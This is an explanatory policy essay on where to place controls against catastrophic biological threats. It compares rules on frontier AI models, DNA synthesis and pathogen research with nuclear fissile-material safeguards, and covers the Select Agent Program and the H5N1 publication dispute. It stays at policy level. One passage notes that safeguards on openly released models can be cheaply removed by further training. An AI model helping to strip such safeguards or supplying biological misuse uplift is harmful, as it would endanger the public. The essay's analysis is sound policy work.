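# Where to control catastrophic biological threats: pathogen research, frontier AI models, DNA synthesis or misuse

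## How a biological threat is produced and where controls can be placed

A catastrophic biological threat is a pathogen or toxin that could kill far more people than an ordinary outbreak, whether somebody releases it on purpose or a laboratory loses control of it. The stages of producing one run from research through design and laboratory work to release. A control point is a stage at which a rule can block, delay or reveal an attempt. The older control points are the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and the laws against biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order came later, and policymakers have added AI models since about 2023.

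Much of the current debate is about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some critics think rules on these models act too early in the process, and others think too late.

### The stages

The chain begins with research into how pathogens infect, spread and resist treatment, which scientists do mostly to prevent disease. This research produces knowledge, data such as genetic sequences, and stored pathogen samples. Governments can control who holds the samples. The United States, for example, requires registration to possess, use or transfer the pathogens and toxins on its list of select agents. Governments can also refuse to fund an experiment. US policy uses the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" for experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful, with significant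 consequences for society. A government-wide US policy of 2026, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, requires researchers, institutions and agencies to identify and assess the riskiest work before it receives public money.

Developers train AI models on some of this knowledge and data. A law can apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Developers can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and monitor how customers use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them some advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

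At the design stage, someone chooses an agent or works out how to change one, and the result is still only information. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe how researchers used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which proved viable in the laboratory. Chan et al. found no published study in which a new human pathogen was designed with AI and then confirmed experimentally. An attacker who uses a pathogen that already exists in nature needs little or no design.

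The next step is to turn the design into DNA or RNA. Commercial providers make both to order, and synthesis screening means checking the orders and customers before shipping. The remaining steps are laboratory production, which takes equipment, materials and skill, then release, and finally spread if the agent is contagious. Disease surveillance, treatment and vaccines limit the damage after release. Criminal law is harder to assign to one step, since police can arrest someone for planning an attack long before any release.

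Upstream means earlier in this chain, towards research, data and computing power, and downstream means closer to the harm, towards physical production and release. Not every threat passes through every stage. Someone who steals a sample from a laboratory doesn't need an AI model or a DNA synthesis company, so controls on those would not prevent the theft.

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, has mapped safeguards onto the stages before an attack and recommends nine measures (RAND, 2026). Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one widens the screening of biological materials and their buyers. Two involve monitoring AI models for misuse and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The remaining three are early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to an outbreak. RAND counts these three as deterrents,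 reasoning that an attack is less attractive if it is likely to fail or expose the attacker.

### Dual use, uplift and open weights

Almost everything in the chain before release also has beneficial uses, which specialists call dual use. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes the risk to the combination of frontier models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing, each of which is useful on its own. Regulators can therefore rarely ban a stage outright and instead have to decide who may have access to it.

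Frontier models work mainly in ordinary language, while specialised biological models are trained mainly on biological data to predict or design molecules or genetic sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) drew a distinction that much later writing has kept, between language models, which chiefly make existing abilities available to more people, and biological design tools, which raise the limit of what the most skilled could do. The distinction is now less clear because AI agents built on language models can operate the specialised tools, but it still matters for regulation. Developers can train a language model to refuse requests that sound malicious, but as Chan and colleagues point out, a model whose inputs and outputs are genetic sequences has no representation of what its user intends. Safeguards for such models have to be external, through decisions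 about who gets access and checks on the output.

Access is hard to control once a developer has published the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Monitoring use, revoking accounts and screening outputs only work if the developer still runs the system, so Chan and colleagues consider the decision to release the weights more important than any later safeguard. Such releases are also common in biology. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined the 57 leading ones in detail; 82.5% of those 57 had at least one open-source component.

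An AI model helps an attacker only to the extent that it gives uplift, an increase in their chance of success compared with using the other resources they would have had, so a chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. A model can also give real uplift on written tasks but little in the laboratory, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with the nerve gas sarin in Tokyo in 1995, also had a biological programme, led by a man with a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink names missing tacit knowledge as the most likely reason that he failed at one step for which he had the written protocols. Whether a model can now supply that kind of skill has to be tested, and trials so far have found larger gains on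 computer tasks than in physical laboratories.

### Too early, too late, or a useful middle

One objection to model rules is that they act too early, because a model produces only information, and harm still needs physical steps and a person willing to commit a crime. On this view, the law should control the equipment and materials, punish the criminal, and leave a general technology alone. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued this in early 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *AI biorisk a dose of reality*, where he called AI "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain". His position has since shifted somewhat. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose rules that cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses.

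The opposite complaint is that model rules act too late. On this view, the dangerous knowledge and data already exist, as do models that anyone can copy, so a rule on the newest commercial model closes only one of many routes to misuse, and controls should apply earlier, to research and data. Few people hold this view without qualification. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, comes nearest among named advocates. She told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that openly available biological tools and data worry her more than proprietary ones. She proposes tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse, but alongside safeguards on models. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, concedes part of the point in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), which states that developers' safeguards may become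 obsolete if others train equally capable models without them.

The premise of the second complaint also weakens its remedy. If sequences and papers are already on thousands of computers, neither a new rule on data nor a rule on models can retrieve them. Ball used the same point to argue for moving controls downstream. Tiered access is most likely to work for unpublished data, and its value depends on how much more dangerous that data would be than what is already public.

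A third group regards the AI model as a useful middle point for controls. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) accept that restricting a capability is a blunt measure, but defend it when later measures are insufficient, the possible harm is large and a targeted restriction is available.

People in these debates use "low" and "high" in opposite senses. Some picture technology as a stack, with chips and data at the bottom and applications at the top, so those who would rather regulate uses say a rule on models is too low. Others picture a river, with its source high up, and would call the same rule too high. "Too early" and "too late" avoid this confusion, but they refer to where a rule applies in the chain, not when it is adopted. A rule that applies early in the chain can still be adopted years after the thing it governs has spread.

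### Five questions to ask of a control

Position alone does not settle whether a control is any good. Five questions get closer:

1. What share of attempts has to pass the control? This is its coverage.
2. What share of the attempts that reach it does it block? This is its stopping rate.
3. What bypass exists, meaning a route to the same harm that avoids the control?
4. Does it act in time?
5. What does it cost legitimate users?

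Suppose 100 people try to misuse a strong painkiller that pharmacies sell only on prescription. Sixty try to get it through a doctor and a pharmacy, and the other forty take leftover tablets from a relative's cupboard or buy from a dealer, so the prescription rule's coverage is 60%. If doctors and pharmacists turn away half of the sixty, the stopping rate is 50% and the rule blocks 30 of the 100 attempts. A forged prescription that fools the pharmacist lowers the stopping rate, while buying from a dealer is a bypass. Better training for pharmacists therefore helps with forgeries but not with dealers. Some of the 30 people turned away will also go to a dealer, so the rule's true effect is smaller than 30 in 100.

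The pharmacist checks the prescription before handing over the tablets, which is the right time to check. But if the prescription rule is introduced after years of unrestricted sale, it covers only new tablets, not those already in people's cupboards. The rule also makes patients in pain wait for an appointment, and some give up.

Anderljung and Hazell put the balance between the second and fifth questions into a formula, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In plain words it multiplies four ratios:

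(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use) × (share of misuses flagged ÷ share of uses flagged) × (effect on the flagged misuses ÷ effect on the flagged uses)

A result above 1 means that the harm the control prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys. Suppose, with invented figures, that one customer in 100,000 intends harm, and that a check blocks 90% of such customers and 1% of honest ones. It will turn away about 1,000 honest customers for each malicious one it meets. The check is still worth doing if one misuse does more than about 1,100 times as much harm as one honest use does good. Such a check would seem absurd for painkillers, but an engineered epidemic would easily exceed that threshold. The formula thus supports strict controls against catastrophic misuse, even if they block many honest customers. It can't be used to estimate how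 many customers are malicious, and nobody has a good count for biological weapons.

### Accidents, lone attackers, groups and states

The answers to the five questions depend on the source of the danger. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates deliberate attacks from accidents during legitimate research, and divides each pathway into planning and physical stages. The same distinction separates biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, from biosafety, which concerns unintended exposure or release. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists that draws on World Health Organization guidance, adds the risk that published information makes it easier for others to cause harm.

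A scientist who causes an accident has a real affiliation and an honest purpose, so she passes synthesis screening and would qualify for vetted access to an AI model. Laws against bioterrorism do not deter her either, because she intends no crime. Containment, training and sometimes a decision not to run the experiment protect the public from her mistakes. Unusually, controls on research address both accidents and attacks, because a pathogen that nobody has made cannot leak or be stolen.

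According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people with the motive for mass murder seldom also have deep biological expertise and resources. Lone attackers usually lack one of these, so withholding materials or information can be enough to stop them, and AI assistance might matter most to them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, splits the danger from lone attackers into several quantities: how many people have the relevant training, what share could make a virus, what share would try, what share the authorities would catch, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. His central estimate for the annual chance of such an epidemic, before any further help from AI, is 0.15%, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The wide range reflects how much of the estimate rests on judgement.

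An organised group can pool skills, money and laboratory space, so it can turn a model's advice into practical capacity more readily than an individual can. But it also has more members and makes more purchases, which gives investigators more to find. Insiders, people who already work with dangerous agents, hold the authorisation that most controls check for, and Chan and colleagues judge safeguards on models less effective against them.

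Whether weak or powerful actors pose the greater threat depends on how many steps an attack requires. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a series of independent steps, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a weak actor has a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, a powerful one has a 90% chance, and there are a thousand weak actors for each powerful one. If an attack takes ten steps, the powerful actor succeeds about 35% of the time, and the chance that any of the thousand weak actors succeeds is about one in ten million. If it takes two steps, the powerful actor succeeds 81% of the time, but about ten of the weak actors succeed too. Technology that removes steps or makes them trivial therefore shifts the danger towards weak actors, who are numerous and hard to monitor.

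States have their own scientists and laboratories and can build AI models or make DNA without outside suppliers, so controls on access have little effect on them. The Soviet Union ran a very large biological weapons programme, but in 2024 CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, considered large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. For states and well-funded groups, RAND puts more weight on raising the cost of an attack and the chance of being caught.

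## Fissile material: controlling the physical ingredient

Fissile material is the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and most of the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading goes into keeping track of it. Governments restrict who may hold it rather than waiting for someone to misuse it. Supporters of strict rules on AI models cite this as a precedent. Critics reply that the comparison is misleading because a model is software, which people can copy. How well the precedent applies to AI models depends on why governments chose to control the material.

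### Why nuclear control rests on material

In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain this. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share before the uranium can be used in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, classes uranium as high enriched once uranium-235 makes up 20% of it, and treats it as material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment.

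Plutonium is the other main fissile material. It occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors produce it when they irradiate uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant can then separate it from the radioactive spent fuel. A third material, uranium-233, is made from thorium, but that process needs uranium to start it.

Every route to a bomb therefore begins with uranium and passes through industrial plants. Someone with a design, a missile and a team of physicists still cannot make a weapon without fissile material. Controlling the material therefore covers almost every case, which no single control on biological threats does. The main exporting countries also follow common guidelines for selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment, so controls apply to the plants as well as what they produce.

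### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 a US State Department committee asked five consultants to work out how the world might control atomic energy. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that March. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

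The consultants first considered the popular proposal of the time, to outlaw the bomb and have international inspectors enforce the ban, and concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security. Much of the work on atomic energy is the same whether its purpose is peaceful or military. A country could lawfully run a reactor that produced plutonium until the day it put the plutonium into a weapon, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that capable scientists would want such a job, but they thought the main difficulty was rivalry between nations. As long as each country ran its own dangerous plants, it would suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to begin secret work as a precaution. The consultants thought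 no inspectors could cope with that pressure.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report saw grounds for hope in the fact that atomic energy needs uranium. Rich deposits form only under particular geological conditions, which puts boundaries on the problem. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, the report said, protection would be vastly more difficult.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all the dangerous activities itself: mining and refining uranium and thorium, enriching uranium, producing plutonium, and researching atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, under some supervision, generating power with fuel made unsuitable for bombs.

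With the dangerous work in international hands, countries would no longer compete over it. Inspectors would also not have to prove what a uranium mine was for. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else would be illegal whatever its owner said, and finding it would be a warning in itself. The warning would also come early. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one of the permitted power reactors might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

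Their argument is the classic case for acting upstream, but it came with two important qualifications. Barnard and colleagues thought no single point of control could be reliable enough on its own, and they wanted some control at every stage from raw material to weapon. They also expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to move. The enrichment plants of 1946 were enormous and used vast amounts of power, but they pointed out that no law of nature required this. Centrifuges have since made enrichment plants easier to hide, because the plants are smaller and use much less electricity.

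The United States proposed a version of the scheme, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations later in 1946. Soviet opposition defeated it, and no international body has ever owned the world's uranium.

### Where the IAEA starts to count

The system that emerged is closer to the one the consultants had rejected. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons keep their own reactors and plants, but they promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check that they do not divert material to them. The agency calls these checks safeguards. The standard terms are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

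Under paragraph 33, safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing. Until the material reaches a set purity, a country has to report little more than certain exports and imports. Full accounting starts under paragraph 34(c), once nuclear material has the purity and composition needed for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Inspectors are supposed to concentrate on the stages where material could readily be used in a weapon and to spend as little effort as possible on the rest.

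The IAEA's controls therefore begin well downstream of the mine, although the consultants of 1946 wanted control to begin at the mine itself. The reasons are partly practical. The agency treats ten tonnes of natural uranium as equivalent to 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched form, and tracking every truckload of ore would be expensive and give little warning. The agreement also obliges the agency to avoid hampering a country's economic development or interfering unduly in its nuclear industry. A control can therefore be effective at a later stage, as long as every route still has to pass through it.

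The basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 89.5 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the half-kilogram difference. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

The form of the material affects how large a loss matters and how soon inspectors should detect it. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It also estimates how long a prepared country would need to convert each material into metal weapon components. The table combines the quantities and conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the detection goals in its 2001 edition. The agency may accept longer intervals than these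 standard goals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or uranium-233 | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
| High enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
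| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals roughly follow the conversion times, but the margin is smallest for metal, the most dangerous material. A country could in principle convert metal in less than the month allowed for detecting its loss, although the conversion estimate excludes transport and weapon assembly.

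The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that they are not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. Adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded. Member states therefore treat the number as a political matter as well as a technical one.

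### What safeguards did not prevent

Safeguards detect diversion but do not physically prevent it. If the IAEA cannot verify that material is still in peaceful use, its board can report this to member states and the UN Security Council, and governments must then decide how to respond. The safeguards agreement therefore describes its aim as timely detection of diversion, and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

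Some countries are also largely outside the system. In the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US), safeguards cover only selected facilities that those states volunteer. In India, Israel and Pakistan, they cover only particular items and sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

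Iraq violated its comprehensive agreement by pursuing a secret weapons programme at sites it had not declared. Inspectors checked the material and sites that the government did declare, so they could find the records there accurate and still miss the programme. Its scale became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991.

In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors found in 1992 that their samples did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. The government refused them access to further sites, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Although inspectors had found the discrepancy 14 years before the test, no government or international body prevented it.

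The IAEA concluded from the two cases that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. Those that do must supply information on their uranium mines and ore plants, among other things. The agency has therefore moved part of the way back upstream, but it asks only for information at that stage and keeps its full accounting for purer material.

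Despite these failures, the system had some value. Iraq had to hide its programme and North Korea had to leave the treaty, and both steps took time and raised suspicion. But the failures show that even a control on a scarce physical ingredient, with near-complete coverage in principle, depends on finding hidden plants and on governments being willing to act.

### Does the argument carry over to AI models?

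Several prominent people have proposed an IAEA for AI or something like it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. A simple argument supports such proposals: we control fissile material, not only its use, so we may control AI models too. Spelled out, it depends on four claims:

- Governments may restrict possession of something that has lawful uses.
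- The possible harm is so great that punishing misuse afterwards is not enough.
- Restricting possession keeps the thing away from most people who would misuse it.
- AI models are similar enough to fissile material for all this to apply to them.

The nuclear precedent supports the claim about possession well, and it is a clear counterexample to the view that law should deal only with crimes and leave technology alone. The reasoning of 1946 also applies to AI, which is dual-use too, and an observer often cannot tell a chemist's request from a terrorist's. But contributing to danger justifies control only when the contribution is large and the burden of restriction is bearable. Horowitz and Kahn note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction,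 yet nobody regulates degrees as weapons.

The claim about harm applies directly to an engineered epidemic but only indirectly to an AI model. Someone with enough plutonium has overcome the main physical obstacle to a bomb, whereas someone with a capable model still has to carry out every physical step of making a biological weapon. How much easier the model makes those steps is an empirical question with no close nuclear parallel.

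Most of the objections concern whether restriction would work. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel that lets some countries have material for energy and denies it to others. Cartels need something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium qualify, but Horowitz and Kahn find no equivalent for AI, because people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely. They also stress that AI has uses in nearly every sector, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a mistaken restriction on AI would do far more harm.

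Their remaining objection is about the balance of power. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is a good reason to doubt that states would accept a nuclear-style bargain over AI. The objection matters less for biological misuse, because a modest improvement in a model could give a particular person enough help to succeed.

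In *AI and the A-bomb*, a more mixed assessment in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) agree that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, but they find one similarity that helps regulators. Both need finite physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced computer chips for AI. Klyman and Piliero think the comparison fails once a developer releases a model openly, because others can download it and cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. Private firms also do most AI development, producing 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments produced two.

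Klyman and Piliero exaggerate the contrast between nuclear technology and AI when they add that only the former has a sharp line between civil and military use. They treat reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, but some power reactors run on fuel that contains recycled plutonium. The consultants of 1946 saw this overlap and still thought control possible if an international body took over the dangerous steps from rival nations. The lack of a natural line between good and bad uses of AI is therefore not a decisive objection to controlling it, and the ease of copying AI is a much stronger one.

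The founders of nuclear control also considered controlling information, but did not expect it to be enough. Competent physicists everywhere knew the basic science, and the American, British and Canadian leaders concluded in 1945 that secrecy offered no adequate defence. Acheson's committee estimated that the first information the plan would disclose might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year effort. The committee still wanted to release the details of bomb construction last, so secrecy remained a secondary safeguard. But the main barrier had to be material, because a country that learned the physics still lacked the uranium. Model weights are information, so the nuclear precedent, taken literally, is a better argument for controlling the physical steps of a biological attack than for controlling models.

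### Material, pathogens and weights compared

Biology also has no ingredient as easy to control as uranium. Pathogens rank below fissile material but above model weights on most of the properties that make control feasible.

| | Fissile material | Pathogens | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Comes only from specialised plants | Varies widely; many occur in nature or in ordinary medical laboratories | A few developers hold the most capable ones; anyone can obtain published ones |
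| Copying | Impossible; more material takes more uranium and more plant time | Living agents multiply | Exact copies at almost no cost |
| Detectability | Plants are often large, and inspectors can test for traces | Laboratories look much like those that make medicines or vaccines | A stored copy is a computer file; training a frontier model takes a large data centre |
| Quantity needed | Kilograms | No useful minimum, since a small sample can grow | One copy |
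| Civilian use | Power, medicine and research | Research, diagnosis, vaccines and treatments | Almost every sector |

Copying is the biggest problem with the comparison to nuclear material, because nuclear accounting works only if removing material leaves a shortfall. A store that loses 8 kg of plutonium is 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. Much the same is true of a living culture, so the rules on holding dangerous pathogens depend heavily on registering people and laboratories.

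Scarcity also varies within each column. The smallpox virus no longer circulates, and only two laboratories in the world hold authorised stocks, so it is much more like fissile material than a bacterium that doctors treat every week is. A frontier model is also scarce if its developer has never released the weights, and the developer still decides who may use it. Such a closed model can be protected as long as nobody steals it or publishes an equivalent. Klyman and Piliero's claim that it is next to impossible to prevent the misuse or spread of finished models therefore fits open-weight models but goes too far for closed ones.

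### Chips as the closer parallel

Supporters of controls on computing power accept much of this but reply that the right counterpart to uranium is the chip. Chips are physical objects that inspectors could count and that nobody can copy like a file. Their supply is highly concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, while Nvidia dominates their design. Klyman and Piliero reported in 2024 that the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. Chips are clearly a better match for uranium than model weights are in scarcity, difficulty of copying and detectability.

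Barnard and colleagues could propose a monopoly on uranium partly because it had little commercial use in 1946, whereas chips are now among the most valuable goods in world trade. AI Frontiers reports large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to catch up in production eventually, and restrictions give those firms a stronger reason to try.

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is equipment for making the dangerous product, which here is the model. Nuclear inspectors can monitor both the plant and the material that leaves it. If developers publish a model's weights, chip controls still affect who can build the next model, but they don't restrict the published one.

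The IAEA has kept its significant quantity for high enriched uranium at 25 kg since 1980, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a compute threshold loses some of its coverage every year unless regulators revise it. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls on chips can delay the spread of the technology but cannot stop it, and that governments have to decide how to use the delay.

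## Dangerous pathogen research: controlling who holds agents and which experiments are funded

To control pathogen research, governments license the people and laboratories that hold dangerous agents, refuse to fund some experiments, and occasionally try to stop results from being published. They use these controls because they cannot account for pathogens by weight, as they do for plutonium. In the United States, licensing applies to almost anyone who has a listed agent, regardless of who funds the work, while the funding rules apply to institutions that take federal money. Limits on publication are mostly voluntary because the government has little legal power over research it has not classified.

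### Licensing the holders of dangerous agents

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with more than 80 listed pathogens and toxins. In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the program for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to find out what AI regulators could learn from it.

A laboratory that wants to use a listed agent must first apply for registration, either to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for agents that endanger people or to a branch of the Department of Agriculture for those that endanger crops and livestock. The registration covers only the agents it names, and the laboratory must apply again to add another. The laboratory appoints a responsible official to answer for compliance, and the FBI checks the backgrounds of that official and everyone who will have access to the agents. The FBI also vets private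 institutions, but not government bodies or accredited public universities, which regulators presume already have similar safeguards.

The laboratory must write plans for preventing theft and infection and for responding to emergencies. It must also check its stocks and report any theft, loss or release. Inspectors visit before registration and every three years afterwards, and make at least one visit in between, often unannounced. Some experiments need separate government approval, including certain ones that would make an agent resistant to drugs. A laboratory that breaks the rules can face civil or criminal penalties. It can also lose its registration, in which case it must stop work with the agent at once.

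Regulators use these powers. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that the programme suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered. Between 2014 and 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty met the definition of a restricted experiment, and regulators denied eight of those. Three former CDC officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that registration works well.

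None of this shows how many attacks or accidents the programme prevented, and the three officials had all worked for the agency that helps to run it. But the programme does refuse people, and it would be hard to defend if it never did. It also burdens researchers. One of the former officials, now at a high-containment laboratory, said that a colleague faced a year's wait for registration. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over a fifth of select agent researchers said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. A later literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the rules hold back useful research.

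### The anthrax letters and the insider

Congress created the first version of the programme in 1996, but it covered only laboratories that sent or received listed agents. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress responded in 2001 and 2002 with laws that extended the rules to possession and use and introduced the FBI checks.

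The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for two decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

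If the FBI was right, Ivins carried out the attack that led Congress to expand the programme, and the programme would probably have approved him. He had the training, a lawful job and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, and he kept his access for several years after the new checks began. Wider coverage would not stop an insider, because he goes through licensing and passes.

Background checks mostly find people who already have a record. In 2012 regulators therefore put the most dangerous agents in a top tier and required laboratories to assess, and keep assessing, whether staff who handle them are suitable. This gives colleagues and managers a formal way to act on warning signs, but it works only if they notice and report them.

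### Lists, risk assessments and the lessons for AI

The programme's other weakness is that it relies on a list of known agents and standard precautions. Inspectors can easily check a laboratory against the list, but it cannot include a pathogen that nobody has made yet. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider engineered pathogens the largest biological danger and judge the programme poor at handling them. Several proposals to base it more on each project's risk have failed. The researchers could not establish why, but suggest that inspectors may lack the expertise, or that CDC may fear liability for a wrong assessment.

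Canada combines the two approaches. Anyone there who does potentially dangerous pathogen research, including work on newly engineered agents, needs a licence and has to assess the risks and plan how to control them. Stricter rules apply to a list of known dangerous pathogens.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya see the American and Canadian schemes as precedents for licensing the developers of the riskiest AI models, because both regulate research and development as well as the finished product. They also recommend combining checklists for known AI dangers with case-by-case assessment of new ones. They suggest that if even experts cannot estimate a risk, development may need to slow or pause until they can. They think federal inspectors could do the technical work, although governments have struggled to hire AI specialists.

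The precedent is good evidence that a democracy can require a licence for some research before it begins, without regulating the whole field. It is less helpful for deciding who needs a licence, because an inspector can check whether a freezer contains a listed bacterium, but a developer often learns what a model can do only after training and testing it. Revocation also works differently, since a laboratory that loses its registration can no longer lawfully use its samples, but a developer that loses its licence cannot recall a model it has already published.

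### The H5N1 papers: control at the point of publication

In 2011 two research teams separately produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. A public dispute over the work began only after the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

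In December 2011 a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the two papers' conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments the following month. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. One difficulty with leaving out the details was that nobody had a workable way to give them only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The panel then reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that spring and summer. The Dutch government had made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his final manuscript to the journal.

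Defenders of publication argued that health agencies could use the findings to recognise dangerous changes in wild bird flu, and that other scientists needed the details to check the work. Opponents thought the same details could guide an attacker. Either way, the decision about publication came too late to change much, because the viruses already existed in two laboratories and reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts. Censoring the papers might have slowed someone who wanted to repeat the work, but it would not have reduced the chance of the viruses leaking. To decide whether the viruses should be made at all, reviewers would have had to assess the experiments before they began.

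### From the 2014 pause to the 2024 policy

American policy slowly moved in that direction. The breadth of the term "gain of function" is part of the difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines it as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations happen constantly in nature, and the definition covers much harmless laboratory work, so regulators have to pick out the small part that could cause a catastrophe.

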